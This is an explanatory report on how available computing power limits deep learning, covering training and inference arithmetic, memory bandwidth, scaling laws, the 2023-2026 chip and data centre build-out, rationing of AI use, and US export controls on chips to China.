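# How Available Computing Power Limits Deep Learning in Military and Civilian Use

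## What deep learning needs computing power for

Deep learning is a way of building software in which a computer adjusts a very large mathematical function until its outputs fit a body of examples. Chatbots, translation programs and image recognition all use it. Armed forces use it to sort intelligence reports, to find vehicles in aerial video and to steer drones that have lost their radio link. Every such system needs computing hardware to build the model and again each time somebody runs it. The supply of hardware, and of the electricity, buildings and permits it needs, therefore limits what a company or an army can build and how widely it can use the result. Specialists call the computing power available to an AI system its compute, and measure it in arithmetic operations, or in chips and the time the chips run.

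### Training and inference

A neural network is a function that turns its input into a list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, sums the products, applies a simple rule to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. The stored numbers are the network's parameters, and a large model has billions of them. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To write a sentence, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

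Training sets the network's parameters. They start with random values, and the network uses them to predict the next token in a real text. The training program then calculates how to change each parameter slightly to make the correct token more probable, and makes those changes. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, after which the parameters stay fixed. Running the trained network on new input is called inference, and it requires computing power with every use.

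In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) worked out how much arithmetic it takes to train and to run a language model. They measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on numbers with a fractional part. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to process a token. Training also requires calculating corrections to the parameters, which takes about another 4N FLOP per token. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6 × N × D FLOP for a training text of D tokens.

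Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text needs 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers on its H100, an AI chip released in 2022, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half of the multiplications because one factor is zero. Without this shortcut, the peak is about 990 trillion. Real training runs reach less than half of that because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta got 380 to 430 trillion useful operations a second from each chip when it trained the largest Llama 3 model on 8,000 to 16,000 H100s.

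At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s per chip, 10,000 chips finish the example run in about 18 days, while 1,000 chips take half a year. Either way, the run uses 4.4 million chip-hours. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which puts the total at about $9 million. The owner of the smaller cluster waits longer for results and loses more time whenever a run goes wrong.

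The 6ND rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text. For a network shaped like the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 (80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide), Kaplan and colleagues' formula puts this extra work at about 8 per cent of the 2N figure when the text is 8,000 tokens long, and at more than 100 per cent when it is 131,000 tokens long. The rule also needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. *UberWeb* (2026), which still treats 6ND as the standard estimate, counts only the parameters active for a given token, but the machine must hold all the parameters in memory.

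Inference with the example model takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, far less than the whole training run, but the total grows with use. Training takes 6N FLOP per token and inference takes 2N, so inference matches the training run's total once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, here 45 trillion. Erdil notes that the total cost of running language models has already reached the cost of training them, and in some cases passed it.

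### Why memory sets the speed of an answer

An H100 could do the arithmetic for one token of the example in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, but a single user waits about 300 times as long because the chip has to fetch the parameters first. Stored at one byte each, the parameters fill 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory packaged beside the processor. The chip reads this memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading all the parameters once takes 21 thousandths of a second, which allows about 48 tokens a second. The processor's internal memory holds only about 50 megabytes, so the chip has to read all the parameters again for the next token.

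Erdil puts this into a formula. The time per token is the larger of two quantities:

- reading time, p × N / B, where p is the number of bytes per parameter and B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second
- arithmetic time, 2 × N × b / C, where b is the number of users served at once and C the chip's speed in FLOP/s

Adding users increases the time spent on arithmetic but not the time spent fetching parameters. Once the chip has fetched a parameter, it can apply it to many people's tokens before fetching the next, so extra users add almost no delay until the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. In the example, at the H100's peak 8-bit speed, that happens at about 295 users. A commercial service with a steady flow of many customers therefore gets far more work from each chip than an office where a few people ask questions occasionally.

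The preceding calculation holds only for short texts. To avoid repeating work, the software stores some intermediate results for every token a user has sent or received. With the layout of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and again one byte per number, these results take up about 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. The parameters leave 10 gigabytes free on an H100, which is enough for seven such conversations rather than 295.

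Operators therefore spread a model over several chips, which also shortens the reading time because each chip reads only its share. The chips must then exchange results after every step, and these exchanges take longer as the group grows, so adding chips eventually slows each answer. Erdil's equations, applied to the example, give the fastest answers with about 16 chips, which produce some 310 tokens a second, six and a half times the speed of one chip. Erdil concedes that the equations are crude, but their result is roughly the right size. In 2024 the fastest commercial service using Nvidia chips delivered about 150 tokens a second from Llama 3 70B.

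Faster memory directly speeds up text generation. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists memory bandwidths of 4.8 terabytes a second for Nvidia's H200 and 8 for the B200, enough for 69 and 114 tokens a second in the one-user case. An ordinary desktop or server processor moves only about 50 gigabytes a second, by the estimate in *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), and has to perform 20 operations on every byte it loads to keep its arithmetic units busy. Generating text for one user involves only four operations per byte, even with each parameter compressed to half a byte. At that compression, the example model would occupy 35 gigabytes and produce a token every 0.7 seconds. An answer that requires 10,000 tokens of written reasoning would take nearly two hours, compared with three and a half minutes on the H100. Small machines, including drones' onboard computers, have to run much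 smaller models.

Measuring chips by FLOP/s alone can be misleading because it leaves out memory and the links between chips. In November 2026 the research institute Epoch AI introduced an index that includes all three. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### What more compute buys

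A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its compute. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this curve to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. A lower loss means the model gave more probability to the tokens that actually came next. N is again the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because the way a sentence continues is never fully certain. The second term is the error added because the network is finite, and the third is the error added because the model has seen a finite amount of text.

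The original constants were inaccurate because the fitting program had stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart and refitted the curve, obtaining E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The new constants, unlike the original ones, agree with the rule of thumb that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given training budget. At that ratio, the formula gives the following values.

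| Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Predicted loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.530 | |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.131 | 0.399 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.955 | 0.176 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.878 | 0.077 |

Compute increases a hundredfold from each row to the next, but each improvement is less than half the previous one. The largest model used in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, so the last two rows are extrapolations.

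According to the formula, a model with 1 billion parameters can never get below a loss of 2.174, however much text it is trained on. The 10-billion-parameter model in the table already has a lower loss. Hardware that can hold only a small model therefore limits how far extra training can reduce the error.

The 20-to-1 ratio minimises the loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the computation needed to run the model. The example model, with 214 tokens per parameter, far exceeds that ratio. Spending the same 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the 20-to-1 ratio would produce a model of about 229 billion parameters, with a predicted loss of 1.920 instead of 1.930. In exchange for its slightly higher loss, the example model needs less than a third of the memory and arithmetic per token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this overtraining as a deliberate choice by developers who want a small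 model that needs little computation at inference.

### From lower error to usefulness

People want language models to write correct code or reliably summarize forty intercepted phone calls, but performance on such tasks is only loosely related to a model's loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse as the loss improved, or followed no clear pattern. Some of this irregularity comes from the testing. On one set of common-sense questions, performance was erratic in the first group of experiments the paper examined but regular in a second, which used a different number of answer choices and differed in some other details.

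Some evidence suggests that loss does predict capability. Meta's engineers forecast the score of their largest Llama 3 model on a set of science questions from runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute, and their forecast was only slightly too low. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work in which loss tracks capability closely across changes of model size and design, provided the training data stay the same. Loss seems to be a fair guide for a developer who keeps to one training recipe and has checked the task in question, but it is a poor guide for comparing models trained on different data or predicting performance on a task nobody has measured.

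Small changes in error can also matter more than they appear. If a job has 100 steps and a model gets each right 99 per cent of the time, it completes the job 37 per cent of the time, assuming that mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them. At 99.9 per cent per step, it completes the job 90 per cent of the time. A modest gain on the scaling curve may therefore make an impractical model useful, though it may make no difference if the steps were already easy.

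Spending more on computing also brings diminishing returns. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, projected that raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would increase the share of its programs that passed tests from about 65 to 75 per cent. A budget of $1 billion would raise it to about 80 per cent, and $1 trillion to 90 per cent. The best actual results had already exceeded those figures when the projection was published, because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

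### Algorithmic progress

CSET's forecast was wrong because it assumed that methods would stay the same. Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that the same result takes less compute. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues' laboratory had built Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They then used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher.

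Researchers often multiply physical compute by such savings and call the result effective compute. If a method halves the compute required, 1,000 chips can do the work of 2,000. How fast the savings accumulate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a rough guess of a tenfold reduction in training compute each year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and suggests that much of it may come from better training data. Over three years, the ends of that interval compound to factors of 8 and 125,000. For inference, *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. Cheaper hardware and competition among sellers account for the rest.

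These algorithmic gains may also depend on how much compute one already has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM network, and found that the Transformer's advantage widened as training runs grew. A previous estimate put a decade's gains at a factor of 22,000, but at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny run by present standards, the factor could be only 20. The experiments stayed below about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the claims about large models are extrapolated from much smaller ones. If the pattern holds, an organisation cannot count on better methods to make up for a shortage of chips, because the best methods help mostly at a scale it cannot reach.

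### Binding constraints

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets the limit, so more of any other input would not help. For the single user of the H100, that input is memory bandwidth. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed would still write 48 tokens a second. With several hundred users and enough memory to hold their conversations, arithmetic speed becomes the binding constraint. The constraint therefore depends on how the hardware is used, and relieving it makes another input the limit.

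The supply of chips is the most obvious possible limit on computing power. Nearly all of the most advanced chips come from a single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, and production "scales only as fast as the slowest link", according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). In late 2025 the slowest link was perhaps high-bandwidth memory, which three companies make. Electricity is another possible limit, since 10,000 H100s draw up to 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. Money can also be a limit. At the H100's release price of $34,000, those 10,000 chips cost $340 million, although renting them for the 18 days costs a small fraction of that.

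A developer can have enough chips but too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens to make the best use of its training budget, fourteen times the text in the example. Developers also need skilled staff to keep thousands of chips busy. A team that reached only half of Meta's efficiency would need 36 days for the 18-day run. Governments may send secret data only to machines and buildings that security officials have cleared, so they cannot use idle chips elsewhere to process it. Commercial firms seldom face this limit.

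The world's stock of compute is therefore a poor guide to what one user can reach. The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at that time, according to Epoch AI. Everyone else rents from them, buys from what remains or goes without. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* describes a hypothetical case in which a single open model runs on all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40 per cent of the world's supply by FLOP/s. The exercise is useful for questions about total demand, but no customer has all those chips. A firm is limited by its contract and its budget. An analyst on a classified network, which the government keeps physically separate from the internet, can use only the chips installed on that network, and a drone out of radio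 contact has only the processor it carries.

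## The civilian data centre build-out of 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and within a year demand for AI chips exceeded what factories could produce. Companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and on data centres, the buildings that house, power and cool them. Supply still fell short of demand in 2026, and AI companies began to ration their customers' use of large models.

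### From lithography machine to working server

An AI chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. TSMC prints circuits on the wafer with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. ASML makes about 70 of these machines a year, according to *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, notes on an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. TSMC then cuts the wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory dies.

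TSMC joins logic and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Its method, CoWoS, places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026).

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. The memory has to arrive before packaging starts. Server makers then mount the chips in racks, 72 to a rack in some of Nvidia's recent systems, and a cloud company installs the racks. Installation took CoreWeave, a firm that rents out AI chips, about three months in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year.

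If existing factories can fill an order for computing hardware and existing buildings can house it, the buyer has usable compute in roughly four to seven months. The wait is longer if the buyer needs a new building. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in just under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a collection of research based on satellite images and building permits.

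### The scarcest step, year by year

The binding constraint on chip production was packaging at first, and memory replaced it during 2025.

| Year | Scarcest step in chip production | TSMC's packaging capacity at year-end, in wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Packaging | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| 2024 | Packaging | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| 2025 | Packaging at first, then high-bandwidth memory | 65,000 to 75,000 |
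| 2026 | High-bandwidth memory | 120,000 to 140,000 (projected) |

In late 2024 and early 2025, four American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. TSMC expanded fast enough to ease the packaging shortage, but each new chip also needed more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the H200. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and that memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

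Part of the evidence for these shortages is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI infers that packaging and memory limited production in 2025 from the share of world supply that the four designers used. They used more than 90 per cent of each, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production. But hardly anyone else buys high-bandwidth memory or this kind of packaging, so the designers' share would be high even without a shortage. Their share also rose in early 2025 partly because American export controls had shut out Chinese buyers.

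The behaviour of buyers and sellers is more convincing. All three memory makers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines. Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. In October 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) still treated memory as the limit and used projected memory shipments to work out how many chips the industry could make.

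Packaging is also still in short supply. Cortex Advisory, citing the market research firm TrendForce, put the shortfall at about 20 per cent in early 2026 and expected it to narrow to about 10 per cent by the end of the year.

Logic wafers were easier to get because AI chips are made on the same production lines as chips for phones and personal computers. AI chip designers could outbid the makers of those devices instead of waiting for a new factory. Getting wafers this way will become harder as AI takes a larger share of the output and as Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process.

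Patel expects the lithography shortage later, in 2028 to 2030, according to notes on his interview. Every gigawatt of AI chips requires 3.5 lithography machines by his count, so the roughly 700 machines that should exist by 2030 could support at most 200 gigawatts, even if they made nothing else. Patel also says electricity and data centres were the bottleneck in 2024 and 2025, whereas Epoch AI's figures for that period point to packaging and then memory. Both accounts can be right, since packaging limits how many chips TSMC can finish and electricity limits how many of them their owners can run.

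### How fast the world's compute has grown

Epoch AI publishes several data series on the build-out, and their growth rates differ by a factor of two. The figures below come from its work on chip sales, inference capacity, and the computing and electrical power of individual sites.

| Quantity | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year since 2024, roughly 6-fold in 2023 | 9 months since 2024 |
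| Computing power of all AI chips sold to date | 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 | about 9 months |
| Capacity of those chips to run AI agents | 4.6-fold in the same year | about 5½ months |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024 | 7 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | about 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024 | 10 months |

The sales series starts from chip companies' reported revenue. Researchers use it to estimate how many chips of each type were sold, then convert those counts to H100 equivalents by comparing peak speeds on 8-bit numbers, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes. Nvidia and its competitors often record a sale when they deliver to a server maker, some time before anyone can use the chip. Of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million would have been running by then if the delay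 was three months and 12 million if it was six, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Growth of 2.5-fold a year is roughly in line with trends in spending and prices. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, and a dollar has historically bought about 30 per cent more computing power each year. Together, these trends give 2.2-fold annual growth. In 2023 Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold as buyers rushed to get the new H100, an increase that nobody has repeated since.

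Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant, and the figures fluctuate as new chips arrive. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* records that the computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of units rose by 65 per cent.

The surge of 2023 also explains why the total stock of compute grew faster than sales for a time. If companies bought one unit of compute in 2022, six in 2023 and then 2.5 times as much each year as the year before, the total, ignoring chips bought before 2022, would grow sevenfold in 2023, 3.1-fold in 2024, 2.7-fold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in 2026. The real stock has followed a similar path. It grew about 3.3-fold a year on average from 2022, according to Epoch AI, and its growth has now slowed to nearly the same rate as that of sales.

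The capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power because recent chips have improved more in memory than in arithmetic. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, drawing at each step on a long record of what it has already done, so this work depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips was growing 4.1-fold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for computing power.

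The size of the largest data centre depends on how companies distribute their chips as well as on how many they have. At the end of 2025 the largest was Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, with 470,000 H100 equivalents. That was about 3 per cent of the compute then running worldwide, so a company could build a larger one by concentrating chips at one site, even in a year when total production barely grew. Newer chips also perform more computation per watt, so a site's computing power has grown faster than its electricity supply.

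Ownership has become more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, the five companies that hold most of the world's AI compute raised their share from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. The total grew so quickly that everyone else's holdings still rose about sixfold. These figures measure ownership rather than use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, mostly from these same companies, and together they used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working total.

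### Rationing in 2026

Whether this hardware is enough depends on how much text each request involves. Epoch AI considers a hypothetical case in which all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips run one open model. The output figures below assume that the model is Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, and that every answer is 1,000 tokens long.

| Input per request | Output from all the chips |
|---|---|
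| 8,000 tokens (ordinary use) | 20 billion tokens a second |
| 25,000 tokens (typical coding agent) | 6 billion tokens a second |
| 128,000 tokens (long agent session) | 500 million tokens a second |

Making the input sixteen times longer cuts the output fortyfold. The chips could easily handle the world's short conversations, but they might not meet demand from programmers. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as the staff of Apple or Meta, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, and much of that work involves long inputs.

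Demand has also been growing faster than supply. The number of tokens processed has risen about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size has risen 3.4-fold a year, so the ratio of demand to supply roughly triples every year. Epoch AI warns that token counts are an imperfect measure of demand, since they mix large models with small ones and prices changed over the period. If the added tokens came from small models, a tenfold rise in tokens would require much less than a tenfold rise in hardware.

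Still, the companies' behaviour in 2026 points to a real shortage. Anthropic cut customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that developers complained about usage limits and the blocking of third-party tools, which they took as signs of a compute crunch. An unsigned article, *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*, reports that weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, quadrupled between January and March. It also reports that Amazon blamed "capacity constraints" for limiting its growth, and that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up opportunities because it lacked compute. The article mentions that OpenAI had recently scrapped its video-generation model, but does not show that the shortage was the reason.

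Companies set usage quotas partly because most of their subscription prices have stayed the same. A subscriber who runs coding agents all day costs far more to serve than one who asks a few questions, and a usage limit is the simplest way to contain that cost.

Customers who pay by the token face the cost directly. In May 2026 OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, while Kimi K2.6's developer charged $4. Some engineers at Apple could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. These prices give employers a reason to reserve the largest models for work that earns back the expense.

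Epoch AI expects ordinary users to move to smaller models in a prolonged shortage. They would not necessarily lose abilities they already have, because small models have been catching up quickly with older large ones. But they would get new abilities later than customers who can pay for the largest models.

The price of renting chips rose as well, by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. The 70-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier takes 4.4 million chip-hours to train, so a 30 per cent increase on a rent of $2 an hour adds about $2.6 million to its cost.

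Anthropic needed computing capacity badly enough to rent it from a competitor, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts the cost at up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025.

### Money and power

Total spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 per cent of world output. In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of the five largest cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep building. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's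 spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

The leading developers' computing power could grow more slowly even if funding continues. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled each year. A company can keep growing faster than the total only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and these growth rates continue. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent in five. If world compute grows only 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, their share reaches about 80 per cent in a little over three years.

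After that the two companies could grow only as fast as chip production. To keep up fourfold growth, capital spending would have to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth. Without that growth in spending, chips would still improve, and even constant spending would add to the stock of chips for years.

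Power capacity has to grow with the number of chips. By one of Epoch AI's estimates, the New Carlisle campus had grown to about 700,000 H100 equivalents, with 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. That is $50,000 and nearly 1.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. The power figure is more than twice what an H100 itself draws, because servers, networks and cooling also use power. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company's internal forecast for 2027 was in the low double digits of gigawatts.

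Much of this demand falls on American power grids. About 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

The construction plans known in mid-2026 imply slower growth at the largest sites. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026 and Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. The computing power of the largest site would then double about every ten months, compared with seven until now. Growth could still be faster if a company builds a site it has not yet announced, while delays in construction or grid connections would slow it.

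### Researchers and smaller companies

*The Main Resource is the Human*, a 2023 CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers at universities and companies, concluded that talent was probably a bigger constraint than compute for most of them. At the time many policymakers regarded compute as the main bottleneck in AI, and some proposed a National AI Research Resource to give American researchers more of it. CSET argued that compute was a less useful policy tool than they hoped, partly because the computing needs of the largest models were growing more slowly.

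That last point has not held up. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known run, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Our World in Data, or 150 times the example run. At the same speed per chip, a laboratory with 1,000 H100s would need about 75 years to finish it, and renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost $1.3 billion. OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google trained the seven models with the highest compute estimates, though about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate.

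The finding about talent may still be right for most researchers, since few try to train the largest models. But a survey of this kind can understate the effect of scarce hardware, because people who have already chosen projects to suit the machines they have may not report a shortage.

Conditions have become harder for smaller buyers since the survey. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) reports that by June 2026 component shortages were affecting how ordinary companies bought cloud capacity, priced AI projects and planned new infrastructure. Universities and start-ups rent in the same market as Anthropic and OpenAI, and Epoch AI considers the rapid expansion of those two companies the most likely cause of the rise in rental prices.

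Open models make up for some of this. During the first half of 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anyone with enough GPU memory can run one without paying for its training. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, so seven H100s can hold it with 60 gigabytes left for users' conversations. At $2 per chip-hour, a research group could rent them for $14 an hour.

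## Chinese AI companies under American chip controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which AI chips Chinese companies may buy, while American companies have bought as many as they could pay for and factories could make. The controls therefore amount to a rough natural experiment in developing AI with less hardware. Chinese companies kept producing strong models, and in 2026 they trailed the American leaders by about four to seven months on broad tests. It is hard to say how much of that lag comes from the controls, because the American government rewrote the rules almost every year, Chinese companies rented chips abroad and obtained some forbidden ones, and the Chinese government also held back imports.

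### The rules, 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Date | Measure | What it limited |
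|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First chip rule | Chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips; advanced chipmaking equipment |
| November 2023 | Revised rule | Fast chips whatever their links; sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries |
| December 2024 | Memory rule | High-bandwidth memory sold separately from chips |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Chips worldwide and some models' parameters; never enforced |
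| April 2025 | H20 restriction | Nvidia's reduced chip for China; reversed in July |
| January 2026 | H200 rule | Eased the limits: case-by-case review for chips up to the H200's class |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

The 2022 rule applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's arithmetic speed and memory but slower links, at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Chinese companies bought it legally during 2023.

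The revised rule closed that gap by dropping the test of link speed. It kept the China-wide licence requirement, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted. The rule made training much harder but left China a good chip for inference, because Nvidia then designed the H20, which has only about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads its memory faster, at 4 terabytes a second. With the 70-billion-parameter example model, an H20 could write about 57 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 48 on the H100. Arithmetic speed would become the limit at 37 simultaneous users instead of 295, and training the model would take nearly seven times as many chip-hours.

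The AI Diffusion Rule would have replaced this China-centred system with worldwide licensing. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, but the new administration abandoned it that month. Some companies apparently concluded from this that older rules had lapsed too. In May 2026 the government reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed licences, a requirement that the law firm Greenberg Traurig traces to November 2023.

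In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies for this review, but the B200, with a TPP of about 36,000 and bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes a second, does not. The seller may ship China no more than half as many units as it has shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory must test the chips before export.

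Few of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China by July, when Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler described deliveries as a "very small quantity" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), but most had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October and then, without explanation, stopped shipping them.

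By then Beijing was limiting imports to reduce dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Those chips would have nearly as much computing power as Amazon's New Carlisle campus. The figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since 600,000 chips would cost about $20 billion at the H100's release price. But even a much smaller stockpile would mean that Beijing's limits, rather than American rules, were keeping these chips from Chinese companies.

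Chinese companies could also rent computing time on chips in other countries that they could not have imported. The Commerce Department had concluded in 2009 that selling computing time over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A new rule on remote access is meant to stop companies from circumventing the restrictions this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

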